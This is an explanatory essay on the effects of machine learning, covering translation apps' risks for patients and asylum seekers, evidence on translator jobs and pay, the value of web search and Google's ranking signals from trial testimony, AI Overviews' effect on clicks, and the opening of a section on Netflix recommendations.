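Travellers, patients and asylum seekers are badly placed to catch translation errors. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professional translators. These users tend to judge a translation by how well it reads. Clumsy wording lowers their trust more than a wrong meaning does, although the wrong meaning is more likely to mislead them. A system that becomes more fluent but no more accurate could therefore become more dangerous in a clinic. A patient given instructions in a language she can't read at least knows that she hasn't understood them, and may ask somebody.

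A common precaution is back-translation, in which the user translates the output back into the original language and checks whether it still makes sense. Carpuat and colleagues describe an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which people wrote in a language they did not know. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident in their text, but the text was no better. One reason may be that software can turn a wrong word back into the right one, which hides the error.

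Asylum claims have a further problem, because they depend on the applicant's credibility and officials may compare what she says on different occasions. A translation error that would be harmless in a hotel can therefore damage her claim. Suppose an app turns "my cousin" into "my brother" in a written statement, and months later a human interpreter translates the same word correctly at the interview. Both versions are believable, so the difference looks like a contradiction in her account. The applicant cannot read the statement and does not know why the official has stopped believing her.

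Translation quality also depends on the language. Google Translate covers almost 250 languages, but that number doesn't show how well it translates each one. Far more training text exists in Spanish than in most other languages that refugees speak. A good result for Spanish hospital instructions would therefore be weak evidence of how well the app works for a patient or an asylum seeker who speaks one of those other languages.

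Liebling and colleagues interviewed migrant workers in India and immigrants in the United States for a study published in 2020. According to a summary by Carpuat and colleagues, the interviewees found that translation apps did not let them communicate effectively, with serious consequences for their daily lives. The apps have improved since, so the interviews are a poor guide to how often they fail in 2026. They are still a useful corrective to a separate survey of 1,200 British residents, which found high satisfaction but was about low-stakes uses.

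This evidence does not justify banning the apps in hospitals, where professional interpreters are often unavailable. At night, the realistic alternative may be a patient's young child, gestures or no help at all. Carpuat and colleagues worry about people using machine translation too little as well as trusting it too much.

A made-up example shows how an app's effect depends on what patients would have had otherwise. Suppose that out of every 100 patients sent home with written instructions, 40 misunderstand something important if nobody translates them, 10 if an app does, and 2 if a professional does. The app then prevents 30 misunderstandings per 100 patients who would have had no translation, and causes 8 per 100 who would have had a professional one. Overall, it prevents more misunderstandings than it causes if staff use it for fewer than about four patients who would have had a professional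 translation for each one who would have had none. The balance would be worse if confident misunderstandings do more damage than obvious ones. A test that only counts errors in the app's output can measure how often patients misunderstand the app's translation, but not how often they misunderstand with a professional translation or none, or how many lose a professional translation because an app is available.

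## Translators' jobs and pay

Official US figures showed jobs for interpreters and translators growing for years, even though fewer people should be able to make a living from translating if enough hospitals, shops and television companies use apps instead of professionals. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 49.4% more of these jobs in 2018 than in 2008. Google released its free translation app in 2010, near the start of that rise.

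The number of translators can grow even when machine translation has greatly reduced demand for them. Suppose a city had 100 translators in 2010 and, because of immigration and trade, would have had 150 by 2023 without machine translation. If it had 130 in 2023, the number rose by 30%, but there were 20 fewer jobs than there would have been. Nobody was laid off, because employers never created those 20 jobs. Measuring the loss therefore requires an estimate of how many translators there would have been without machine translation, which a headcount doesn't provide.

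### A comparison of 695 places

In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) estimated Google Translate's effect on translator employment by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States. They measured adoption by how often people in each market searched for Google Translate on Google. After the app came out, translator employment grew more slowly in markets where adoption was higher.

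Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of notes on the study, reports that each 1% increase in the use of machine translation reduced employment growth by 0.7 percentage points. If translator employment grew by 10% in one city, it would grow by about 9.3% in an otherwise similar city where use had risen by 1% more. In an essay for the discussion forum Convoco, Frey estimates that machine translation prevented about 28,000 jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023.

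The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 78,300 translating and interpreting jobs in 2023, Slator reported. If the study's estimate is right, there would have been 28,000 more without machine translation, or about 106,000 in total. Machine translation would then have made the profession roughly a quarter smaller, which is a large effect by the one-tenth convention. The fraction is approximate because the study used a different official survey, which may count more translators.

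The study also covers people who use a foreign language at work without being translators, such as bilingual receptionists. Frey reports that significantly fewer job adverts asked for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese in areas that used machine translation heavily. The declines were smaller in IT and engineering. Frey takes this to mean that technical jobs still need people who can handle subtle conversations in another language. It could also mean that adverts for these jobs rarely mentioned languages unless the work depended on them.

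### Are searches a good measure of use?

Google's public figures on searches by area are relative. According to a Google explanation posted in the forum thread of Grau, *What do you make of these statistics*, a term can look unpopular in a region merely because people there search for so many other things. A 1% rise in this measure therefore doesn't mean that 1% more people are using the translator. The figures also miss people who have installed the app and open it without searching. If people in a city moved from the website to the app, searches could fall there while use rose.

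Gabriel Fairman, who founded the translation software company Bureau Works, objects that the people who search for Google Translate are not the people who buy translation. Large companies buy most of it, through agencies and long contracts. Fairman's company sells to this industry and published his remarks on its own website, in Gomes, *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators*, but he has a point, because a family looking up a recipe would not have hired a translator. Searches might still track use at work if people use the same tools there as at home, though that is a guess. Fairman also complains that agencies rarely advertise jobs. This matters less, because Frey and Llanos-Paredes used adverts to study demand for language skills and took their count of translators from the American Community Survey, which surveys households about their work.

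Purely random errors in the search measure would make the estimated effect too small. Other errors could make it too small or too large. In a city with many new immigrants, people probably search for Google Translate more and employers probably hire more interpreters, which would hide some of the damage. In a city whose hospitals have cut their interpreters for budget reasons, people may search more because of the cuts, and the estimate would wrongly attribute those job losses to machine translation.

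### The instrument

To deal with this problem, Frey and Llanos-Paredes used an instrumental variable, which is something that raises the use of Google Translate more in some places than in others but has no other connection with translators' jobs. Researchers predict each area's use from the instrument alone, then compare translator employment with the predicted use instead of the actual use. If hospital cuts drove people in one city to the app, that extra use isn't in the prediction and so can't distort the result.

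The negative relationship held up, but the strength of that evidence depends on the instrument. Researchers can check in the data whether an instrument predicts machine translation use, but they can't check in the same way that it affects translators only through that use. This second condition is hard to meet for translation. An instrument based on smartphone ownership, for example, would probably predict use very well, but smartphones also let a clinic reach an interpreter in another state by video, and they spread first in young, prosperous cities where demand for translators may have been changing anyway.

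Frey and Llanos-Paredes also ran many placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation for outcomes that machine translation should not have affected, such as the number of plumbers. If plumbers' jobs also grew more slowly where people searched more for Google Translate, something other than machine translation must explain the pattern. Such tests can expose a flawed comparison but can't prove that one is sound.

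Small markets and a small survey sample are two further difficulties, unrelated to the instrument. In 2023 there were about 113 translators and interpreters in an average market (78,300 across 695 markets). The public sample of the American Community Survey covers about 1% of the population each year, so it would include about one translator a year from a typical market. The growth rate in any one small market is therefore mostly noise, although hundreds of markets together can still reveal a pattern.

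Translators can also work by email for clients in other states. If a company in Houston stops using a translator in Vermont, searches for machine translation rise in Texas but the job is lost in Vermont, so a comparison of local markets would miss the loss. The method is better suited to interpreters who work on site in courtrooms and hospitals.

The national figure of 28,000 also depends on an assumption about how translator employment would have grown if nobody had used machine translation. No place was without it after 2010, so the data can only show how much more slowly employment grew in heavy-use places than in light-use ones. This comparison also leaves out changes that happened everywhere at once. For example, a national insurer might have dropped all its translators, or cheaper translation might have led companies to translate more and hire people to check it. There is decent evidence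 that machine translation slowed the profession's growth, but the 28,000 is a rough estimate of how much.

### The case for a resilient profession

Michigan Public's article, written for NPR in June 2024, makes the opposing case. After the 49.4% rise up to 2018, Census Bureau data showed another 11% rise between 2020 and 2023. The language-learning company Duolingo had made headlines for replacing translators with AI, but it had cut only 10% of its contractors and no full-time employees. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, argued that people working with software had made translation cheaper, which increased demand. American civil rights law also requires some institutions, such as courts and schools, to provide language services. The economist Daron Acemoglu said the jobs had survived because the software wasn't very reliable.

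The OECD working paper *Not lost in translation* uses online job adverts to track demand for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied data for the paper, also published *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement*, in which its economist Layla O'Kane concludes that translators are using AI to get more done.

Both readings were reasonable at the time, but neither was based on an estimate of what would have happened without machine translation. Vacancy counts show what employers advertised but, like headcounts, don't provide that estimate. They also miss most of the work that agencies give to freelancers they already know, and they include advertisements to replace people who left, which don't add jobs.

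American headcounts have other problems. They count interpreters and translators together, so a rise in hospital interpreters can hide a fall in translators of manuals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its methods after 2018, which makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones, as Michigan Public warned. The Census series began in 2020, when the pandemic had closed courts and cancelled conferences, so some of the 11% rise was probably recovery. Someone whose translation work has fallen from full time to two days a week may still count as one translator.

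### Post-editing

Translators' work has also changed in a way that headcounts don't show. In post-editing, software produces a first version and a translator corrects it against the original. Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators* cites a 2024 market report by Slator, according to which post-editing had become the dominant way of producing translations. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said in a talk that Chinese companies now handle about 40% of translation tasks by post-editing and deliver nearly 30% with no human translator (Fan 2026, *Is AI Taking Translators' Jobs?*).

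Agencies pay less for correcting machine translations than for translating because they expect it to be quicker. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), a subtitler who works from English into Czech says a big agency's rate fell from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. A translator of legal and financial texts says agencies in her field cut their rates per word by about half.

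A lower rate per word doesn't have to mean lower hourly pay, because a translator whose rate halves earns the same by working twice as fast. The Czech subtitler would have to work more than three times as fast. How much time the software saves depends on how good its draft is and how carefully the translator checks it. A translator in Taiwan told the Financial Times that thorough checking means reading both texts at once and is two or three times harder than translating. So a conscientious post-editor's hourly pay may fall by most of the cut in the rate, while a careless one might earn more than before. These accounts come from people a reporter interviewed for a book, so they can't be used to estimate an average for the profession.

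Chinese translators describe something similar in *Translators' Struggles and Career Choices under the Impact of AI Translation* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Huxiu. Since 2024, agencies have lowered their rates by 5 to 15 yuan per 1,000 characters at a time and stopped paying for repeated text, and offers of 30 or 40 yuan have become common at the bottom of the market. The article also reports a larger fall, from 350–500 yuan to 150–200 yuan, but this exaggerates the drop because it compares one agency founder's figure for high-end work in 2017 with the common price for ordinary work now.

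How agencies introduced post-editing may matter as much as the software. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, describe agencies imposing badly paid post-editing through online platforms that split texts into repetitive fragments. They think translators dislike the work more because of these conditions than because of machine translation itself. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that if everyone treats the machine's version as nearly finished, "fixing" it looks like a small task, which justifies paying little for it.

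Moorkens and colleagues think the market is splitting, with cheap work under threat and continued demand for very good translators. Accounts differ on who does the cheap work. The Financial Times found that experienced translators were refusing post-editing and less skilled people were taking it on. Huxiu reports that beginners can hardly get started, because clients choose veterans and the simple jobs people used to learn on pay almost nothing. These accounts could both be true if newcomers can still find post-editing work but can no longer use it to move up.

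### What translators earn

The typical American interpreter or translator earned $57,090 in 2023, compared with about $48,000 for all workers, according to official figures reported by Michigan Public. Yet the Financial Times finds that translators' typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy, for the first time. The two comparisons may use different measures. A few very high salaries raise the average well above what the typical worker earns, so translators can earn more than the typical worker but less than the average.

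Translators' pay relative to the average peaked around 2010 and then began to fall, according to the Financial Times. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a summary of the study by Frey and Llanos-Paredes, reports that wages dipped after 2007 and later recovered as translators moved to harder texts. These findings could both be true, because wages can recover in dollars while falling behind everyone else's. Wages can also appear to recover if the worst-paid translators leave the profession, because the average then covers only those who stayed.

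These wage statistics leave out the self-employed, who have the most to lose. They made up nearly a third of American translators and interpreters in 2023, according to Slator, and the official outlook has no data on their earnings. Surveys fill only part of this gap. Frey cites a 2024 survey in which more than 75% of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their incomes. This was probably the survey by the Society of Authors, a British union for writers and literary translators. The figure is good evidence that translators are worried, but it doesn't measure how much income they have lost.

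### Freelance platforms before and after ChatGPT

Online freelance marketplaces record every job, so researchers can use them to study the effect of a single change in technology. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses a difference-in-differences design to study Google's switch to neural translation in 2016 and 2017. It finds that the switch reduced the number of translation jobs, both across the whole marketplace and for individual translators. The loss was greater for analytical texts than for texts with cultural or emotional content.

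This result supports Frey and Llanos-Paredes using a different method, one that doesn't depend on search data. It also concerns written translation rather than a mixture of translation and interpreting, and it dates from well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Translators had by then been competing with neural networks for more than five years, as Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* points out.

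*AI and Jobs* (2023) compares translators on one platform with matched freelancers in construction design, a field where a chatbot seemed less likely to replace anyone. The matched sample had 2,276 workers. After ChatGPT's release, the number of translation jobs each translator accepted fell by 9.0% relative to the designers. Translation's share of the work they accepted also fell, by about six percentage points, so some translators were apparently taking on other kinds of work.

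Some estimates are larger. Advertised translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to Online Labour Index figures in the Financial Times. There was no comparison group, and some of the fall may reflect the end of the pandemic boom in online freelancing. The figure also covers a longer period than the 9.0% estimate and counts adverts instead of accepted jobs. *AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) that is unrelated to the 2023 paper of similar title, gives a range of 20% to 50% for the fall in online demand for skills that AI can easily replace, including writing and translation. Even a 20% fall is large, but platforms attract short, cheap jobs from clients with no loyalty to a particular translator, and those jobs are the easiest to hand to a machine.

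Narrow systems built for translation caused the losses before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and most of the 28,000 missing jobs date from those years. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so narrow systems did not cause all of the later losses. Those losses can't be divided cleanly between the two kinds of system, because agencies kept using dedicated translation software after 2022 and that software kept improving.

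### The figures up to 2026

By 2026 the slower growth had turned into decline. The Financial Times reports that the number of American translators has fallen markedly in the past five years, and that their share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak. Growth in other occupations may account for part of the drop in share. If total employment had risen by 5% since the peak, a 20% lower share would mean 16% fewer translators.

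The Financial Times data cover only employees, which may be why they look worse than the Census figures for 2020 to 2023. If an employer dismisses a staff translator and sends the same person freelance work, the number of employees falls, but the Census count may not. The Financial Times also shows job growth becoming very slow from around 2010, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 49.4% between 2008 and 2018 unless much of that rise came early or among the self-employed. The timing of the slowdown fits both the spread of Google Translate and the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, and one national data series isn't enough to separate their effects.

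Peng told the book fair in Beijing that the number of people working in translation in China was growing by 0.9% a year, while the value of the industry's output fell in 2025. He warned against too much pessimism because the output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation. That is limited comfort for translators, who no longer earn the money that moves to those companies.

US government forecasters have repeatedly lowered their projections for translators' jobs. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cited an official projection that demand for translators would grow rapidly despite better software. By mid-2024 the forecasters projected growth of about 4% over ten years, and in April 2025 Slator reported that the outlook had worsened again. The projection for 2024 to 2034, as reproduced on the careers site Singulariki, is growth of 1.7%, from 75,300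 jobs to 76,600. That would still be fewer than the 78,300 jobs counted in 2023.

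## Web search: what users gain, and how much of it comes from learned ranking

Search engines replaced no single profession, so researchers can't judge them by what happened to one group of workers, as economists partly could with translation software. They have instead timed people who had to do without a search engine and asked others how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Both methods measure the value of web search as a whole. Working out how much of that value comes from machine learning requires some knowledge of how a search engine orders its results.

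### From a query to a list of results

Before anyone types a query, a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each page it finds. The search engine then builds an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the pages containing each word. When a query arrives, the engine looks up its words and collects the pages listed for them. At Google this gets the candidates "down to the tens of thousands", according to court testimony by Pandu Nayak, a vice-president for search, quoted by Search Engine Land.

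Ranking then puts the candidates in order. Google's traditional approach resembled BM25, a formula that gives a page a higher score if it contains the query's words often, especially the rarer ones. Google now uses more than 100 "raw signals", according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a trial exhibit. The software takes the logarithm of each signal, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Because of the logarithms, doubling a signal from 10 to 20 raises the score as much as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000.

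Some signals describe the page alone. PageRank, one of Google's first, measures how far a page is from a source known to be good, and feeds into a score for the page's quality. Others depend on the query, such as Navboost, which counts how often people who typed that query clicked on each page during the past 13 months.

Learned models supply further signals. Google announced RankBrain, which helps to interpret unfamiliar queries, in October 2015, according to *Click Signals & SEO*, a website about search marketing. In October 2019 Google began using BERT, a language model that interprets each word using the words around it. A later model, RankEmbed, turns the query and the page into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and scores the page by how close the two lists are. It can match "stop a tap dripping" with a page about faucet repair, although they share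 no words. It is very fast and works well on common queries, but it can do badly on rare ones.

Google still relies heavily on signals that its engineers can inspect. In the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim describes almost every signal except RankBrain and the BERT-based DeepRank as "hand-crafted". If something breaks, engineers know what to fix, which Kim considers a big advantage over Microsoft's more complex learned systems.

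For most of these "hand-crafted" signals, engineers choose the shape of a curve and then fit it by regression to page contents, clicks and the judgements of paid raters. Fitting a curve to examples is machine learning in a broad sense, so there is no clean line between the learned part of Google's ranking and the rest.

### What people would charge to give up search

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who tested their valuation of Facebook with real payments, also valued whole categories of online service. Through Google Surveys, they put the same kind of choice to a representative sample of American internet users, this time about giving up a whole category for a year. They collected about 500 answers a year for each of 6 to 15 sums per category. The medians for the six most valued categories were:

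| Category | 2016 | 2017 | 95% confidence interval, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 | $13,947 to $22,080 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 | $6,886 to $10,218 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 | $2,687 to $5,051 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 | $940 to $1,490 |
| Online shopping | $634 | $842 | $700 to $1,020 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 | $240 to $432 |

The 2017 figure for search engines is more than 40% of the average American adult's income, which was about $41,000 in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that many people need search engines for their jobs. Because searching is free, hardly any of this value appears in national output.

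The choices about search were hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did use real payments for Facebook and, with students in a European laboratory, for other services such as WhatsApp and phone maps. The median value people placed on Facebook fell from about $48 a month in 2016 to about $38 in 2017, a change well within the margin of error. These tests give some support to the method, but they can't show whether people exaggerate the value of search when they imagine a year without it.

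Another exercise in the same study gave a far lower value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed people sets of losses and asked them to pick the best and worst in each. Overall, losing all search engines for a year ranked as worse than earning $500 less that year but better than earning $1,000 less. The researchers say this exercise is closer to asking what people would pay for a service, which may explain part of the gap. The range from $500 to $17,530 is too wide to use as a price. The order of the services is more reliable, since search ranked above email and maps under both methods.

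All these sums cover the index and the search box as well as the ranking. In a narrower comparison between two search engines, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, or about $83 a year. That is under 1% of the higher value for search as a whole, and at most a sixth of the lower one.

The estimate comes from the choices of 2,354 people recruited from an online survey panel, who may be unusually willing to change their habits for a few dollars. When the researchers offered Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, 58% did so. A third of them chose to stay with Bing after the payments ended, and most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. A payment of $1 brought Bing's share to 31%, but $25 raised it only to 74%, so a sizeable minority cared a good deal about keeping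 Google. They surely valued it partly for its better ranking and partly because it was familiar.

### Questions answered without a search engine

In *A day without a search engine*, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013) measured the benefit in minutes instead of dollars. They took a random sample of queries from a major search engine and a set of questions sent to the Internet Public Library, an online reference service. Participants looked for the answers either on the web or offline.

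| | On the web | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 87% to 90% |
| Average time, search-engine questions | 7 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Average time, library questions | 9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 66% | 43% |

Searching the web cut the time by about two-thirds for the first kind of question and by half for the second. Both are large effects by the one-tenth convention. The times cover only questions that participants answered both online and offline, so they leave out those people couldn't answer offline, where the web presumably helped most. Raters found library sources more trustworthy and web sources more relevant. Their overall ratings showed no significant difference for the search-engine questions and favored the library's sources for the others.

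Multiplying 15 minutes by the billions of searches people make would overstate the benefit. Few people would spend 22 minutes finding out how old an actor is. Without a search engine, most would not bother, and they would lose only what the answer was worth to them.

The baseline was also a world without the web, rather than a web with cruder ranking. Without search engines, people could still go straight to Wikipedia or ask a forum. Chen and colleagues published their results two years before Google announced RankBrain, so these time savings did not depend on later language models.

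### The evidence from Google's trial

Better evidence on ranking itself comes from the US Department of Justice's 2020 lawsuit against Google. In 2024 a judge ruled that Google was a monopolist and had behaved anticompetitively. One issue was whether rivals could match Google's results without its huge record of what users click. Both sides presented expert testimony and internal documents, and both had an interest in the answer.

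A search engine can learn from clicks which results people probably want. Search Engine World's *Necessary Evil* quotes a hypothetical example from Udi Manber, a former head of search quality at Google. If 80% of people click on the second result for a query and only 10% on the first, the second is probably the one they want, so Google will switch the two.

Some people at Google thought Navboost was the most valuable part of the system. *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, a copy of legal arguments against the company, quotes an internal document: "Navboost has single-handedly given us the quality lead we have over Yahoo". Search Engine World reports an email in which someone at Google rated Navboost above the rest of ranking put together. These are opinions, and Google's opponents had good reason to select them from the files.

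If the opinions are right, the biggest single gain came from Navboost, which barely counts as machine learning. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that it is "just a big table" of queries, pages and clicks and not a machine-learning system, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*. The table's content comes from users, but a programmer could have written the system decades ago. The newer models RankBrain, RankEmbed and DeepRank also depend on users. Google (2023), in an internal talk that became an exhibit, described them as built on its logs.

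Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, tried to measure how much the volume of user data improved search quality. He compared a frozen copy of Google's search engine with a copy in which Google had retrained six ranking components, including Navboost and RankBrain, on less user data. Human raters scored each system's top five results, which were weighted by rank (1 for the first, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on). More data raised the score by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, so the true effect could be zero. On the same scale, Google beat Bing by 3.924 points. Fox concluded that the volume of user data explained only about 3% of Google's lead.

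Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower Google's score by about half a point. The effect of the extra data was therefore roughly a quarter of that drop, and Google's lead over Bing was nearly eight times the drop.

In *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), the plaintiffs' expert argued that the 3% was much too low. Google had retrained only six components, all chosen for their effect on the ordinary list of links, but the score also counts maps, pictures and other boxes on the page. Fox never stated that Google had retrained Glue, a system that uses clicks, scrolls and swipes to decide which of those boxes appear.

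Oard also thought Google's lead over Bing was inflated, which would make the contribution of data look small relative to that lead. Google tunes its components on the same kind of ratings that produce the score, and Bing doesn't. The raters also saw results as they appear on a phone, while an internal document from 2020 described Google as "comparable to Bing" on desktop computers. On phones, Google outscored Bing in all 98 of its own American tests between 2017 and 2020, most recently by 8.1 percentage points, according to the UK government's *Appendix I*, part of a competition inquiry.

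Fox's test would also miss the benefit of fresh clicks, because a frozen copy of a search engine can't use them. On the day of the terrorist attack in the French city of Nice, for example, people who searched for "nice pictures" suddenly wanted news. A version of Glue that uses only the last 24 hours of data could respond within minutes by hiding the usual row of pretty images.

These objections are persuasive about the direction of the error, but Oard gave no corrected figure to replace the 3%. The test also did not measure how much of Google's overall quality comes from learning from users, because both versions had learned from them, one from fewer users than the other.

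### How much more data improves results

The Navboost document and Fox's finding of a small effect can both be right if a search engine learns a lot from the first clicks on a query and little from later ones. Two studies of smaller search engines support this.

Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms with no recorded Bing searches in the previous year and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. They counted only changes in clicks that came from changes in the ranking, because fading interest in a query can also affect clicks. They estimate that each doubling of past searches, whether from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000, adds about half a percentage point to the top result's click rate. They also estimate that having all of Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, but they call this projection speculative because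 it extends results from new queries to established ones.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment at a much smaller company. In April 2020, the German search engine Cliqz kept its algorithm and index fixed for the study and varied only the amount of user data. More data improved the results substantially for rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, and hardly at all for popular ones. Assessors who didn't know which engine produced the results rated Cliqz about as highly as Google on popular queries, but well below it on rare ones.

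Klein and colleagues conclude that Google should have to share data with small rivals, while Allcott and colleagues find that sharing it with Bing would change little. Both can be true if the curve is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of data improves results by about the same amount. Bing has about an eighth of Google's share of desktop searches in the United States, so access to Google's data would double Bing's data about three times. Cliqz was far smaller, so its data would have doubled many more times.

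Neither study compares learned ranking with the best rules that engineers could write by hand, and nor does anything from the trial. Academic benchmarks often compare language models with BM25, and the models usually score higher, but BM25 alone is a weak substitute for a hundred carefully tuned signals. The fair test would give half of a search engine's users the best hand-written ranking and the other half the learned one, but no large company has published such a test.

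There are only hints about how it would turn out. Nayak said that Google got better results by combining its traditional signals with those from DeepRank, so the language model had not made the older signals redundant. Kim credited Google's lead to years of careful handiwork, which also suggests that rules matter a lot. But both engineers had reason to stress that handiwork, because they spoke when the court was considering whether to make Google share its data. Kim repeatedly warned that competitors could use the data to copy it.

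### How far position alone moves clicks

A top result attracts clicks partly because it is the best answer and partly because it is at the top. To separate these effects, researchers have to reorder the results without changing them. Allcott and colleagues did this for some of the Google users they had paid to try Bing, using a browser extension that reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on every page.

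| On Bing | Normal order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a click on the top link | 23.7% | 8.4% |
| Searches with a click on any ordinary result | 34.3% | 26.8% |
| Searches with a click on an advert | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| Average original rank of the results clicked | 1.6 | 5.1 |

If people had hunted down the same pages wherever they were, the average original rank would have stayed at 1.6. If they had clicked by position alone on a page of ten results, it would have risen to 9.4. The actual figure is a little under halfway between, so position and content mattered about equally. (With eight results per page, position would account for about 60% of the shift.)

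People who saw Bing's results in reverse order rated its links as less relevant than other switchers did, although even the reversed results were about as good as Google users had expected Bing's to be. Yet few left Bing because of them. Bing's share of searches was 3.4 percentage points lower in the reversed group, with a standard error of 2.9, so the effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. This is a surprisingly weak response to reversing the results, but two weeks may be too short to see the full effect, and these people were being paid to use Bing for most of that time.

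Adverts pay for search, and clicks on them doubled, so a company that made its ordinary results somewhat worse could earn more from each search and, on this evidence, lose few users.

*An engine not a camera* (2024) reports a randomised experiment on Google and Bing that included swapping the first and second results. Position mattered more for queries with many candidate results, presumably because several of the pages would meet the user's need. Ranking has little effect on where someone goes after typing the name of their bank, but a large effect on which of twenty similar shoe shops gets the next customer. The paper treats the effect of position as a measure of a search engine's power over other businesses, and relates it to the European Union's Google Shopping case, which concerned whether Google favoured its own service.

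Position also biases the data that a ranker learns from. Nayak described an early signal that compared how often a link appeared with how often people clicked on it. For "currency conversion", the first link might get the most clicks merely because it came first, and the signal would then keep it there. A Google engineer had to design a version that accounted for position. Manber's rule is safer because a second result that gets eight times as many clicks as the first does so despite its lower position.

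### AI-written summaries above the results

In May 2024 Google began showing many American users an AI Overview, a short written answer above the links. A version of Gemini, Google's general model, writes it, drawing on web pages that the ordinary ranking system finds. Ranking therefore now influences which pages a language model uses, as well as which ones people read.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users and found that a summary appeared on about 18% of their searches. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a summary.

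The study is observational, and summaries probably appear most often for questions that a sentence or two can answer, where people would click less anyway. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem, in which Agarwal and Sen tested the summaries on 1,000 users for two weeks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same experiment, the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches without any click by 33%. In the observational study, the click rate was 47% lower with summaries (8% rather than 15%). If the two figures are comparable, the summaries caused most of that difference.

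For the web as a whole the loss is smaller, because most searches in the panel had no summary. If searches with a summary would otherwise have had the same 15% click rate as those without, the summaries removed about 8% of all clicks on ordinary results. Losses differ widely between publishers. A site that explains medical terms may lose far more than one that sells train tickets.

Some sites may gain from the summaries. Earlier work found that they increased engagement on the discussion site Reddit, in contrast to the findings for Wikipedia in the study of website traffic. According to that study, the difference arises because Reddit seldom ranks near the top of the ordinary results but is among the sources that the summaries cite most. Wikipedia already ranked high, so it had more ordinary clicks to lose.

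Fewer clicks are no loss to users if the summary has told them what they wanted to know. If so, they might be expected to like the service better, but the experiment found no improvement in reported satisfaction. The clicks matter to publishers either way, because many depend on visits for income. Competition authorities in Britain and the European Union are examining the summaries.

The accuracy of these summaries is harder to judge than their effect on traffic. Google says it shows a summary only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", but it doesn't publish the criteria. A summary can misstate its source, or repeat it faithfully and still be wrong because the source is wrong. Searchers will miss most errors of either kind because so few of them click on the sources. Any error rate should also be compared with that of searching without summaries. In the experiment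 by Chen and colleagues, a third of the answers that people found to factual questions on the web were wrong.

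## Film and series recommendations on Netflix

Unlike a search engine, a recommender system usually has no query to work from, so it has to predict what a person wants from what that person and others did before. Netflix is unusually well documented because the company ran a public contest on the problem and its researchers have published estimates of how much less people would watch if the recommendations were worse.

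### Filling in a table of ratings

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could improve its recommendations by 10%, as Mitchum (2026) recounts in *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* Teams had to predict how customers would rate films they had not yet rated. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) describes this as completing a table of films and viewers in which many cells are blank.

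The winners, in 2009, used a method called matrix factorisation. It gives every film and every viewer a short list of numbers, called factors. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the viewer's first number by the film's first number, does the same with the second pair and so on, and adds up the results. In this made-up example there are two factors, which happen to correspond to action and romance:

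| Viewer | Submarine thriller (2, 0) | Wedding comedy (0, 2) | Spy romance (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | ? |

Cleo has not seen the spy romance. Her predicted rating is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 stars. Both people who have seen it gave it 3, so an average of their ratings would have predicted 3 for her.

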